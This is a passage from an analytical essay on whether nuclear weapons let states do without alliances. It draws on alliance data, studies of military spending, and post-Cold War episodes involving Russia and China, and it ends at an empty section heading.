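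Each side may therefore be right about a different period. Monteiro's comparison with the Soviet Union works for China around 2015, but not for the much poorer China of 1995. Preponderance is a good explanation for the 1990s, when scholars first expected a coalition, but it has weakened since, though how far is still disputed. Lind (2024) describes a debate in which some scholars and policymakers think unipolarity endures or that Chinese power has peaked, some see China as a peer competitor, and others see a multipolar world. Until supporters of the preponderance explanation say how narrow the power gap must be before balancing returns, they can explain any further delay by saying the gap is still too wide.

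### What the nuclear factor contributed

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one cause, each enough to produce it. Taking away one of those causes would leave the outcome unchanged, but that wouldn't mean the cause was irrelevant. Russia's failure to balance against the United States in 1995 may have been overdetermined. Without its nuclear weapons, Russia would still have had a collapsed economy and no strong ally. If the American lead had been much smaller, Russia would still have had thousands of warheads to deter an attack.

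The comparison below shows which conditions were present in each case. The entries for power and threat are judgments, because nobody can measure exactly when a power gap becomes too large to overcome or when a government becomes afraid.

| Case | Secure second strike? | Stronger state's lead too large to overcome? | Serious threat from the stronger state? | Coalition against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
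| Germany and Japan facing the United States, after 1991 | No | Yes | No | No |
| China facing the United States, 1990s | Doubtful | Yes | Some | No |
| Russia facing the United States, after 2002 | Yes | Probably, but less so over time | Growing, in Russian eyes | No |
| Britain and France facing the Soviet Union, from the late 1960s | Yes, though small | No, with American help | Yes | Yes |
| Great powers facing the leading sea power, before 1945 | No | Varied | Usually limited | Seldom |

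A state did not need a secure second strike to stay out of a coalition, as Germany, Japan and the rivals of earlier sea powers show. Having one was not sufficient either, because Britain and France had nuclear weapons and stayed in a coalition. It is harder to say whether Russia or China in particular needed one, because that depends on what they would have done without their arsenals. There is no case of a major power that seriously feared the United States and had capable potential allies but no nuclear weapons.

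Nuclear weapons most likely contributed. They made conquest so dangerous that states had less to gain from a coalition, at a time when the American lead made one hard to build and distance made the threat less urgent. Craig's proposal to combine nuclear deterrence with preponderance allows for this. William Wohlforth, who is closely associated with the preponderance explanation, still thinks in *Article Review 17* (2012) that unipolarity makes a coalition against the leading state exceedingly unlikely. But he concedes that it does not fully explain why there was so little conflict among the major powers, and that one must at least add the American decision to provide security in important regions.

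Nuclear weapons probably contribute more to the lack of balancing now than they did in the 1990s. China is much richer and better armed, the United States openly treats it as a rival, and Russia has fought a major war against a country armed by Washington and its allies. The other two explanations therefore give Russia and China weaker reasons not to form an alliance than they once did, yet the two countries still have no mutual defense treaty. Their secure arsenals are one good explanation. Another is mutual distrust, which might have prevented an alliance even if neither had nuclear weapons.

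## Do nuclear-armed states rely less on alliances?

If nuclear weapons can replace allies, a state that acquires them should then have fewer defense pacts or depend less on the ones it keeps. No published study appears to estimate directly how acquiring nuclear weapons changes a state's alliances. The closest research examines military spending and how a protector reacts when the state it protects builds a bomb. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and most of their treaties are public, so a list of those treaties is a reasonable place to start.

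### Defense pacts before and after the bomb

Many scholars who count alliances use the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which sorts treaties by what the signatories promise. States in a defense pact promise military help if someone attacks an ally, while those in a consultation pact promise only to talk. The table classifies the nine states' main treaties this way, for the year before each state acquired nuclear weapons and for 2026. The acquisition date is the date of the first test, except for Israel, which has never announced a test, and Pakistan, which had weapons about a decade before it tested them.

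| State | Acquired | Main defense pacts the year before | Main defense pacts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Wartime coalition only | NATO, Rio Treaty, Japan, South Korea, Philippines, Australia |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Britain, France, China, Finland and most of Eastern Europe | Collective Security Treaty Organization (with five former Soviet republics), North Korea |
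| Britain | 1952 | NATO, Brussels Treaty, Portugal, Iraq, Jordan | NATO, Portugal, Germany |
| France | 1960 | NATO, Western European Union, Southeast Asia Treaty Organization | NATO, European Union mutual-defense clause, Germany, Greece, Poland |
| China | 1964 | Soviet Union, North Korea | North Korea |
| Israel | 1967 | None | None |
| India | 1974 | None | None |
| Pakistan | About 1986 | None | Saudi Arabia |
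| North Korea | 2006 | China | China, Russia |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. India's 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union promised consultation, so it doesn't count. The United States made Pakistan a conditional promise of help in 1959 but never treated it as covering a war with India.

The United States, Pakistan and North Korea have more pacts than they did before they had nuclear weapons. Israel and India had none and still have none, and Britain and France never left NATO. Only Russia and China clearly have fewer partners. They matter most to the argument that nuclear weapons replace alliances, but the timing of their losses doesn't fit it. The Soviet Union founded the Warsaw Pact in 1955, six years after its first nuclear test, and lost those allies when its power in Eastern Europe collapsed. China's treaty with Moscow expired in 1980, but the alliance had broken down before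 China first tested a nuclear weapon.

North Korea is the hardest case for the claim that nuclear-armed states rely less on alliances. It is a weak state that fears the United States, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Yet it renewed its treaty with China in 2021 and signed a new one with Russia in 2024. Perhaps it doubts that its missiles would survive an attack. Or perhaps the Russian treaty had little to do with security, since Russia needed shells and North Korea needed oil, food and military technology. We can't determine which explanation is right from the list of pacts alone.

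### Giving protection and receiving it

The number of alliances a state has does not show whether it gives protection or receives it. This matters because nuclear weapons make their owner a more attractive ally. PoliSciData's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, a summary of research by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, reports that formal alliances with nuclear powers help deter attacks. The two scholars also traced the stationing of nuclear weapons abroad from 1950 to 2000 and found that it did not make the promise of protection more credible. A non-nuclear state can therefore gain a good deal from a treaty alone, and other states may ask a new nuclear power for one.

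In September 2025, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia agreed to treat aggression against either as aggression against both. Saudi Arabia is very unlikely to defend Pakistan against the Indian army, but it has lent Pakistan money for decades, and Pakistan has soldiers and nuclear weapons to offer. China supplies most of Pakistan's imported arms but has no defense pact with it.

Britain's record after its first nuclear test in 1952 is mixed. It joined the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization in 1954 and the Baghdad Pact, with Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Pakistan, in 1955. Britain was mainly a protector in the Baghdad Pact, and it later supported the alliance by basing nuclear-capable bombers in Cyprus, which was cheaper than keeping a large army in the region. So a state can acquire nuclear weapons and then sign more treaties because it feels able to honor them.

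Britain also acted with less regard for its protector, the United States. Jahangir's World Times' *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* describes nuclear weapons as a partial substitute for alliances, because a state with its own source of military power risks less when it does something an ally opposes. In 1956, a year after its first nuclear bomber entered service, Britain attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without consulting Washington. The bomb may have made this decision easier. But France joined the attack more than three years before its own first nuclear test, so British leaders probably didn't need a nuclear arsenal to defy the Americans. The arsenal didn't help Britain withstand American pressure either. The United States refused to support the pound, and Britain stopped fighting within days. In 1958 Britain signed an agreement with the United States for close nuclear cooperation.

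### How a protector reacts

How much a state relies on its ally after building the bomb depends partly on the ally, which can change its own policy. Anderson, Debs and Monteiro (2019), in *General Nuclear Compellence*, try to work out when an ally will change its policy and in which direction. "Compellence" means getting another state to do something, and "general" means that a new arsenal can have this effect without a crisis or an explicit threat.

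Their reasoning starts from the danger of escalation. Once a state has nuclear weapons, any war it fights could become a nuclear war. Its protector can reduce that danger by giving it enough help that it never needs to use them. Or the protector can step back, so that at least it stays out of the war. Three conditions determine the result:

- A state that is already stronger than its enemies is unlikely to need nuclear weapons in a war, so the bomb changes little.
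- A weak state with a firm alliance becomes more independent. Its ally had already accepted the risk of nuclear war on its behalf.
- A weak state with a loose alliance gets more help if its protector cares about its security and region, and loses help if the protector doesn't.

France fits the second description. In the late 1950s it spent about a tenth as much on its military as the Soviet Union, but it had NATO's protection and between 40,000 and 70,000 American troops on its soil. After France's 1960 nuclear test, de Gaulle kept French troops returning from Algeria out of NATO's command. In 1962 he turned down American Polaris missiles because he would have had to integrate them into NATO's war plans. He eventually asked the alliance to remove its bases from France. Anderson and colleagues treat this as a benefit of the bomb, since France now depended less on the United States. Yet de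 Gaulle had already withdrawn the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command in March 1959, almost a year before the test. He wanted both independence and the bomb, and it is difficult to say how far he would have gone without the bomb. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 also brought France back toward its allies fairly quickly, although the French arsenal was growing.

Because the Soviet Union had little interest in protecting China, the theory predicts that China would lose Soviet support and gain American concessions after its first nuclear test in 1964. Both happened. Beijing counted 4,189 incidents on the Soviet border between the test and March 1969. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, offered to withdraw two-thirds of the American military personnel from Taiwan soon after the Vietnam War ended. But the Soviet Union had been withdrawing its support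 for years before the test. The American offer came almost seven years after it, when Washington also wanted help in ending the Vietnam War and a partner against Moscow. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge these other motives and argue only that the concessions would have been less likely without the Chinese bomb. That weaker claim is reasonable. If it is right, an arsenal can also reduce the need for a coalition by leading the stronger state to demand less, an effect the substitution argument leaves out.

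Israel fits the idea that nuclear weapons substitute for alliances worst. It had asked the United States for a formal guarantee since the late 1950s, and the United States kept refusing. By May 1967 Israel had nuclear weapons. American arms sales to Israel rose from an average of about $80 million a year in 1960 to 1967 to $1.1 billion a year in 1969 to 1973. According to Anderson and colleagues, the American government wanted the arsenal to stay secret because an open one might have drawn the United States and the Soviet Union into a confrontation. To keep it secret, Israel could never make nuclear threats, so it needed enough conventional weapons to win its wars without them. Israeli strategists understood this and thought of the bomb partly as insurance against American abandonment.

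The arms sales also rose for other reasons. France, until then Israel's main supplier, imposed an embargo in June 1967, and the Soviet Union was rearming Egypt. American military loans had begun to grow in 1966, before Israel had a weapon. Anderson and colleagues reply that the program was already influencing Washington before it produced anything. They may well be right. The historian Avner Cohen, whom they quote, calls the bomb "perhaps the single most important cause" of the change in American policy. Even if the bomb was only a secondary cause, Israel depended far more on the United States after acquiring nuclear weapons than before. The table does not show this because Israel has no pacts in either column.

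Some states have even planned to use their nuclear weapons to get an ally's help rather than to replace it. Vipin Narang, who classifies how smaller nuclear powers intend to use their arsenals, calls this a catalytic posture. A government with this posture would prepare a weapon in a crisis and expect a stronger state to intervene before the weapon was used. Narang attributes the posture to Israel until 1990, to Pakistan until 1997, and to South Africa, which had weapons from 1979 to 1991 and is the fourth case that Anderson and colleagues examine.

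Acquiring the bomb may therefore have loosened one alliance, helped to end another and strengthened a third. Averaging the three cases might show no effect, even if nuclear weapons mattered a great deal in each. The cases also differ from that of Russia and China after 1991, when neither country had a protector and the question was whether the two nuclear powers would protect each other.

### Whether arms replace allies

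The substitution argument is a special case of an older idea, that arms and allies are substitutes, so a state with more of one will seek less of the other. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, tested the general version by asking whether states with defense pacts spent less on their militaries. They used 5,889 country-years (one observation per country per year) from 1950 to 2001, and controlled for the size of each country's economy, its rivals' military spending, wars, its form of government, and its own military spending the year before.

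DiGiuseppe and Poast found that defense pacts as a whole made no detectable difference to military spending, but that the type of ally mattered. States with a democratic ally spent about 5 percent less, and states with a non-democratic ally spent somewhat more. DiGiuseppe and Poast think democracies are more reliable allies because a democratic government that breaks a ratified treaty has to get around its own laws and institutions. A state with such an ally can therefore safely buy fewer weapons.

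Five percent sounds small, but budgets carry over from year to year. In their main model the coefficient for a democratic ally is −0.0525 on the logarithm of spending, and about 0.903 of any change persists into the following year. The effect of an alliance that lasted forever would be

−0.0525 / (1 − 0.903) = −0.54

which is a fall of about 42 percent. After twenty years, by their own simulation, the state spends 39 percent less than one with no allies. The result held when they allowed separately for membership of NATO. Once they allowed for the Warsaw Pact as well, the estimated extra spending by states with non-democratic allies fell by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant, so Soviet pressure on the pact's members may explain part of it.

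These findings concern how allies affect a state's arms, but the substitution argument is about the reverse effect. DiGiuseppe and Poast estimated that as well, in a model that let arms and alliances affect each other. The more a state spent on its military, the less likely it was to have a democratic ally. They found no such relationship for non-democratic allies, and the estimate was slightly positive.

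DiGiuseppe and Poast's models contain no variable for nuclear weapons, so they can't show whether a second-strike capability has the same effect as a larger army. Their results do suggest a non-nuclear reason why no coalition formed against the United States. By their standard, neither Russia nor China was a democracy in the 1990s. If a non-democratic ally doesn't let a state spend less on arms, each had little to gain from a pact with the other, whether or not its missiles would have survived an attack. But most countries in the sample are much smaller than Russia or China and may have chosen their allies for different reasons.

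*Nuclear Strategy and Traumatic Events* (Goulart, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, examines nuclear weapons and military spending after an international crisis leaves a state dissatisfied. Such a state may be more willing to take risks and may start to rearm, but it should feel less need to rearm if it has nuclear weapons. The sample covers 3,660 country-years from 1960 to 2001, of which 243 belong to nuclear powers. Goulart found that nuclear powers armed less than other states after such a crisis only if they planned to use nuclear weapons solely in retaliation and had no serious claims against other countries.

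This gives the substitution argument some support, because the effect appears where the argument implies it should. But the effect comes from very few states. Goulart uses Narang's classification, which puts only China, India and (from 1991) Israel in the retaliation group, for at most 77 country-years. The label is also generous, because it implies a clear second-strike capability. China receives it from 1964 onward, but Wu Riqiang found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured even in 2000. Goulart's result may therefore apply more to governments with modest nuclear plans than to governments with secure arsenals.

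Butt (2015), in *Do Nuclear Weapons Affect the Guns-butter Trade-off?*, is more skeptical. He studied Pakistan because a poor country in an expensive arms race with a larger neighbor should have welcomed the chance to stop. Instead, Pakistan kept up the conventional forces it had before the bomb, mainly because it wanted to change the status of Kashmir. Butt concludes that nuclear weapons replace other arms only when a state accepts its borders and faces threats that nuclear weapons can deter on their own. He found that these conditions were rare and temporary in the seven other nuclear powers he examined.

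China in the 1980s is the closest case. Goulart reports that Butt mentions it as a possible example because China cut military spending as a share of its economy by more than half between 1979 and the mid-1980s, despite two setbacks in its conflict with Vietnam. According to Wu, Chinese leaders became confident of their ability to retaliate at about the same time, which may have contributed to the cut. However, Deng Xiaoping had also decided to put economic growth ahead of the armed forces, and a fast-growing economy lowers the military share even if the budget stays the same.

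Military spending is an imperfect measure of how much a state relies on allies. Pakistan's army exists partly to contest territory that nuclear weapons cannot win, and a government might keep such an army without feeling that it needs another state's protection. Butt's evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that a nuclear power can stop arming, but less against the idea that it can do without allies.

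### What a better test would measure

With nine cases, or ten if South Africa counts, one unusual government can change the result, and adding more years of data on the same governments helps little. A larger problem is that states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. Avery Goldstein showed that Britain, France and China all built theirs partly because they doubted their allies. Goulart finds that four kinds of shock can set off nuclear programs: the loss of an alliance, sanctions, lost territory and crises with unsatisfactory outcomes.

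An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose twenty states have one ally each, and ten of them lose it. Five of those ten then build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers now have no allies, while the other fifteen states have an average of 0.67. The bomb had no effect on alliances, but the comparison makes it look as if it replaced them. The comparison also leaves out the states that never built a bomb because an ally protected them well enough. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* warns that even treaty allies might come to see nuclear weapons as their best guarantee, but calls the relationship between alliances and proliferation "hardly linear".

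A fairer test would compare states that built the bomb with states in a similar position that did not. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, set out rules for judging how threatened a state was, how strong it was relative to its enemies and how much protection its allies gave it, both for states that acquired nuclear weapons and for states that did not. A researcher could match the two groups on these points and then see whose alliances changed more.

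Studies of this question should measure how much a state depends on its allies, not how many treaties it has. DiGiuseppe and Shea argue that only allies who receive American signals of support rely on them and cut their military spending, so two states with identical treaties may depend on them to very different degrees. Better measures would include foreign troops on a state's territory, the share of its weapons that comes from an ally, and whether its war plans would fail if the ally did not fight. DiGiuseppe and Poast score peacetime military cooperation, giving the highest mark for joint bases or troop deployments. But they base the score on what each alliance provides for, so it would probably not reflect France's departure from NATO's command, when American troops left France but the treaty stayed the same.

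NATO in the 1960s allows a rough comparison of this kind. France, which had nuclear weapons, made American troops leave, while West Germany and Italy, which had none of their own, let them stay. This is what we would expect if nuclear weapons substitute for alliances. But Britain had nuclear weapons before France did, and American forces still use bases there.

A test of the substitution argument would also have to count from when leaders trust their second-strike capability, which may be long after their country's first nuclear test. For China, that moves the date from 1964 to the mid-1980s, if Wu is right about when its leaders became confident. By then the Soviet treaty had expired, and China's only remaining defense pact was the one with North Korea, which it still has.

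## What nuclear weapons did not protect

Since the Cold War, Russia's former allies in Eastern Europe have joined NATO, and Russia has lost most of its influence in Georgia and Ukraine. In 2022 it also lost access to about $300 billion of its own money. China could not stop the United States from arming Taiwan or cutting off China's supply of advanced computer chips. Both countries had nuclear weapons throughout. If a secure second-strike capability can substitute for a coalition, these losses need explaining, because a strong coalition might have prevented some of them.

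### Interests short of survival

A threat of nuclear retaliation is easiest to believe when the defender is about to lose everything anyway. Major powers also care about many things they could survive losing, and a nuclear threat to protect these is much harder to believe.

| Interest | How another state can damage it | Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over neighbors | Offering them trade, aid or membership in an alliance | Carrying out the threat would destroy the country that the threatening state wants to keep close |
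| Disputed territory | Arming or defending whoever holds it | The land is worth less than the cities the threatening state would put at risk |
| Trade and finance | Sanctions, frozen assets, export bans | The harm is gradual and reversible, so no single step seems worth a nuclear war |
| Sea lanes | Stopping merchant ships far from their home ports | A blockade takes few shots, so the blockaded state would have to start the escalation itself |
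| The regime | Encouraging protest, an election defeat or a coup | Most of the people bringing the government down are its own citizens |

The Soviet Union is a famous example of the last row. It had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it fell apart in 1991, and the weapons did not help its leaders.

In the inequality R × D > G, the potential damage D from the weapons is the same in every row. The chance R of retaliation is much lower than in a war of conquest, because leaders are so unlikely to order it. But a war can also become nuclear without anyone planning it. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute over something that matters to both sides, but not enough for either to launch a strategic nuclear strike on purpose. They may still fight over it with conventional forces, and the fighting might escalate beyond their control.

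If a war over an island has a 2 percent chance of becoming nuclear, the attacker's expected loss is 2 in the invented units used earlier, where D is 100. That would deter a state that hoped to gain 1 but not one that hoped to gain 10, although a cautious leader might hold back in either case. Freezing a bank account brings no armed forces into contact, so its risk of accidental war is close to zero. Nuclear weapons should therefore give some protection to disputed territory and almost none to trade, finance or influence over a neighbor's politics.

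Paul Avey's review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons help a state deter others but not compel them to change course. They think this is largely because the side defending the status quo tends to care more about the outcome. In many of the Russian and Chinese cases, the other side had already acted, so a nuclear threat would have had to make it stop or back down.

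### The stability-instability paradox

When two rivals can both survive a first strike, nuclear war between them becomes less likely, but they may feel safer fighting conventional wars and so fight more of them. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, traces the idea to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who stated it clearly in 1956, though it later became associated with a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) credits Robert Jervis with a more general version from 1984, in which a military balance that is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war becomes less stable at lower levels of violence.

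Political leaders knew the argument too. Avey recounts that Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council heard it in May 1958 and that Eisenhower was skeptical. Deng Xiaoping took it more seriously. He warned that if both sides had nuclear weapons, perhaps neither would dare to use them, and concluded that "conventional war is possible."

American strategists feared that a stable nuclear balance would tempt the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe. According to Trager, many of them wanted to make any war there more likely to escalate into a global nuclear war. In effect, they proposed to deter a conventional war by somewhat raising the risk of a nuclear one. Russia adopted a similar policy forty years later, when it had become the weaker side.

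The evidence for the paradox is thin. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses it to explain the repeated clashes between India and Pakistan, which fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. But the two countries had already fought three wars before either had a usable arsenal, so nuclear weapons may not have caused the fourth. Avey notes that Kargil is the only war between two nuclear-armed states in the dataset that scholars most often use. If the paradox were strong, there should have been more such wars. States may have avoided them because, as Jervis points out, even a small clash can grow into an all-out war.

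When the paradox does operate, it favors whichever side has the better conventional forces. After 1991 that was usually the United States.

### NATO enlargement and Kosovo

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, after years of Russian protest. Russia lost its influence over a region it had dominated since 1945, but nobody had attacked its territory or missiles. Threatening to destroy Warsaw would only have confirmed Poland's reasons for joining. Russia's nuclear policy still changed. NTI's *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine* describes how the dispute over enlargement moved nuclear weapons to the center of Russian debate and created the impression that Russia might use them in a wider range of situations.

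On March 24, 1999, less than two weeks after the three countries joined, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. It had no authorization from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. This time Moscow did try nuclear threats, or at least hints. PIR Center's *Russian Nuclear Reaction to the Kosovo Crisis* (1999), written by Russian arms control analysts while the bombing was still going on, counts three:

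- On the day the strikes began, President Boris Yeltsin said on television that there were things Russia could do but that they would "run counter to our conscience".
- The next day, unnamed generals talked of moving short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus.
- On April 9, Gennady Seleznyov, the speaker of the lower house of parliament, said Yeltsin had ordered nuclear missiles retargeted at the NATO countries taking part.

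None of this was very convincing. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said that "some forces" wanted to use his country for nuclear blackmail and that it would not agree. Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Issues New Threats over Kosovo* reports that the Russian foreign ministry and missile forces denied the retargeting order, and that American officials said the Kremlin had assured them there would be none. Yeltsin warned that day of a European and possibly a world war if NATO pushed Russia into the conflict, but his government usually said it would stay out. NATO kept bombing until Yugoslav forces began to leave Kosovo in June. PIR Center judged that the West had ignored the hints, and called this a failure of Russian nuclear policy.

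Russia's nuclear weapons failed to protect Yugoslavia because Russia had no treaty obligation to defend it and had to compel NATO to stop an attack already under way.

Russia was angry about the bombing of Yugoslavia, but it still protected a major trade deal and did not act as if it expected to be attacked next. Arms Control Association's *NATO Strikes Against Yugoslavia Cloud U.S.-Russian Arms Control* describes how Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov turned his plane around over the Atlantic and canceled a visit to Washington. He then asked parliament to postpone its vote on START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear arms. But on the day the bombing began, a Russian minister signed an agreement that helped rescue a $12 billion sale of uranium to the United States.

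In June, about 200 Russian soldiers reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO's peacekeepers did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow's tough act likely to backfire* read this as a bid for a larger role in the peacekeeping force. Russia got a role but not its own sector. The soldiers probably gained Russia more than its nuclear hints had.

Russian planners worried that NATO might one day attack Russia as it had attacked Yugoslavia. According to NTI, Russia's Security Council apparently told the military in April 1999 to find ways to deter a limited conventional attack of that kind. Under the resulting policy, which Russian officials called "de-escalation", Russia would threaten a limited nuclear strike to make up for the West's overwhelming superiority in modern conventional weapons (Sokov 2014, *Why Russia Calls a Limited Nuclear Strike "De-escalation"*).

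This episode supports the substitution argument where survival was at stake. Russia had just seen what the United States and its allies could do to a weaker state, and it responded by relying more on its nuclear weapons rather than looking for an ally. Later in 1999 Russia began a second war in Chechnya, a breakaway region inside its borders, and destroyed much of the regional capital. Western governments criticized the war but did not intervene. In December Yeltsin publicly reminded President Clinton that Russia had a full nuclear arsenal. The contrast with Kosovo only suggests that nuclear weapons kept NATO out of Chechnya. NATO would probably have stayed out anyway, since even a conventional war on Russian soil would have been enormous.

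### Georgia, Ukraine and the frozen reserves

In November 2003, protests over a rigged election drove Georgia's president from office. A year later, the Orange Revolution in Ukraine overturned the fraudulent victory of Viktor Yanukovych, whom Moscow had backed. Both new governments wanted to join NATO. Russian leaders blamed Washington, but American support consisted mostly of diplomacy and grants to civic groups, and nobody could plausibly threaten nuclear war over that. Russia instead banned imports of Georgian wine and briefly cut off Ukraine's gas.

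In February 2008, Vladimir Putin said Russia might have to aim missiles at Ukraine if it joined NATO and accepted American missile defenses. Two months later, NATO promised Ukraine and Georgia that they would become members one day, but gave neither a plan for joining. Putin's remark may have influenced that decision, although Germany and France had several other reasons to be cautious. In August, Russia invaded Georgia and defeated its army in five days. But the Russian army performed poorly enough to embarrass the government, which began a major reform that autumn and later a ten-year rearmament program worth about 20 trillion rubles. These gave Russia conventional forces it could use to defend interests that its nuclear weapons could not protect.

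Russian troops seized Crimea after protesters drove Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president, out of Kyiv in February 2014. Putin said a year later that he had been ready to put nuclear forces on alert. When he launched the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who tried to interfere would face consequences they had never seen in their history. In both cases Russia attacked with conventional forces and relied on its nuclear weapons to deter others from intervening.

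This resembles the stability-instability paradox, though E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* argues that the concept is potentially misleading here. One reason to agree is that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so the paradox can describe only the confrontation between Russia and NATO. In that confrontation, no NATO government sent its army to fight, but many sent weapons, money and intelligence. Avey suggests that American support for Ukraine may be a case of leaders trying to frustrate a rival while avoiding direct conflict.

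Nuclear weapons did not fully protect even Russian soil. In August 2024, Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for more than half a year. Russia drove the Ukrainians out with conventional forces and North Korean soldiers. The occupied area was too small to endanger the Russian state, so Ukraine could reasonably expect Russia not to use nuclear weapons over it.

Russia also came close to making a nuclear threat over financial sanctions. On February 26, 2022, the United States and its allies announced that they would block the Russian central bank from using its foreign reserves. The next day Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert, citing "illegal" sanctions and hostile statements by NATO leaders. The allies still froze nearly half of Russia's reserves, and later used the income from the frozen money to back loans to Ukraine.

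Russia coped by restricting the movement of capital and selling its oil elsewhere. Its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023. China's help mattered a great deal to Russia even though Russia had thousands of warheads, which limits the argument that nuclear weapons substitute for allies. But Russia needed commercial help, which China could provide without promising to fight.

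### Taiwan, the Belgrade embassy and computer chips

In June 1995, the United States allowed Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to visit Cornell University, where he had studied. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and saw the visit as a step toward independence. It fired missiles into the sea near the island that summer and again in March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. The missiles did not deter the United States, which sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, or scare voters away from Lee, who won easily.

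The closest thing to a nuclear threat was a private remark reported by Chas Freeman, a former American defense official. Freeman said a senior Chinese officer had told him that the United States would not fight for Taiwan because it cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. By Freeman's account, the officer meant that Washington could no longer threaten China with nuclear weapons as it had in the 1950s, because China could now retaliate. The officer was talking about deterring an American nuclear attack, and that kind of deterrence could not keep the carriers away.

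China's build-up of conventional weapons made American intervention near Taiwan far more dangerous without China having to make a nuclear threat. China had a few dozen short-range ballistic missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1990s and more than 1,000 by about 2010. It also added submarines and a ballistic missile designed to hit ships. Michael Beckley cited this build-up in arguing against Monteiro.

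On May 7, 1999, during the Kosovo war, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologized and said it had used an outdated map, an explanation that many Chinese people did not believe. The bombing also hurt China's prestige, but a nuclear threat over a single air raid would have been absurd, and China had no good way to respond. It suspended military contacts and arms control talks, let crowds throw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and eventually accepted compensation.

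The bombing had larger effects later. According to Cunningham (2022), in *Strategic Substitution*, it led China to look for new ways to put pressure on the United States, and China turned to what she calls information-age weapons, such as cyberattacks. Kania's (2025) review of Cunningham's later book, *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, describes a "limited war dilemma" in which China wanted to achieve its aims by force while keeping the risk of nuclear war low. A state in this position could threaten to use nuclear weapons first, as Russia did, or build an army that could win outright. In a talk at UCLA, Cunningham explained that China's Cold War forces were not well suited to either option, and that its leaders wanted credible leverage quickly. Cyberattacks met that need better than either option.

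These weapons are meant to work through the accidental risk described earlier. If China struck American networks, the United States would have to worry that the conflict might escalate to nuclear war. Cunningham uses "strategic substitution" to mean using such weapons in place of conventional superiority. The term does not directly concern replacing allies, but her account does show China looking to its own weapons for a remedy. In July 2001, two years after the bombing, China and Russia signed a friendship treaty, but they promised only to consult each other if either felt threatened.

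American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment cut China off from machines it could not make. Beijing does not appear to have considered a nuclear threat. It spent heavily on its own chip industry and restricted exports of metals that American factories needed. After China tightened its controls on rare earths in October 2025, each government agreed to suspend some of its newest restrictions for a year. China won a concession because its threat to withhold exports was easy to carry out and, unlike a nuclear threat, proportionate to the dispute.

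### Why nuclear powers do not relax

In all these cases, nuclear-armed states competed hard. Lieber and Press, who had argued in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, tried to explain in their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* why countries that nuclear weapons make "fundamentally safe" still strive for better arms, allies and strategic territory. They argue that stalemate, in which neither side can win a war or escape destruction, gives less security than theorists of the nuclear revolution claim.

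Building a bomb is relatively easy, but stalemate requires an arsenal that will reliably survive an attack, which took even the Soviet Union more than a decade of arms racing to build. Air University's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, an American air force officer's review of Lieber and Press's book, describes how they test the common standards for how large an arsenal must be. They reject both the view that having some weapons is enough and more demanding standards, leaving only the ability to destroy the attacker's society. A small arsenal may even endanger its owner. In Avey's summary of the book, a few vulnerable missiles help to prevent an attack in peacetime, but they give the enemy a strong reason to strike first once a war has started.

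A nuclear stalemate may also not last. An opponent may develop better sensors, more accurate warheads or missile defenses, so even a state with a survivable force has to keep improving it. A stalemate may also leave a state needing to deter a conventional attack. If that state has the weaker conventional forces, it will want nuclear weapons suited to limited strikes, since a threat to destroy the world is hard to believe. The stronger side will want to be able to destroy those weapons. Russian policy after Kosovo fits this description closely.

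Like China's recent build-up, Lieber and Press's book weakens the claim that nuclear states can stop arming more than the claim that they can do without allies. By their standard, China was far from safe in the 1990s, yet it made no defense pact with another major power. Their account does not explain why.

In a review of Lieber and Press's book that shares its title, *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, Craig and Amadae (2021) object to the inference that nuclear competition must be strategically sensible because states have kept it up for so long. They point out that the United States refused to recognize communist China for thirty years, a policy most historians now regard as a mistake. They also note that American military planners prepared to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but political leaders made major concessions when war seemed possible over Berlin and Cuba, despite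 a huge American nuclear advantage. Nina Tannenwald defends deterrence in a similar way, and the argument is a good reason not to infer leaders' beliefs from weapons programs.

Craig and Amadae also overstate how much nuclear weapons protected Russia and China. They write that after the Cold War, the two countries' arsenals made it too dangerous for the United States to invade either one or "even to seriously coerce them." They are persuasive about invasion, but the claim about coercion was already doubtful in 2021 and became much harder to defend in 2022, when the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves and Washington restricted chip exports to China.

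### Avey's reply to the skeptics

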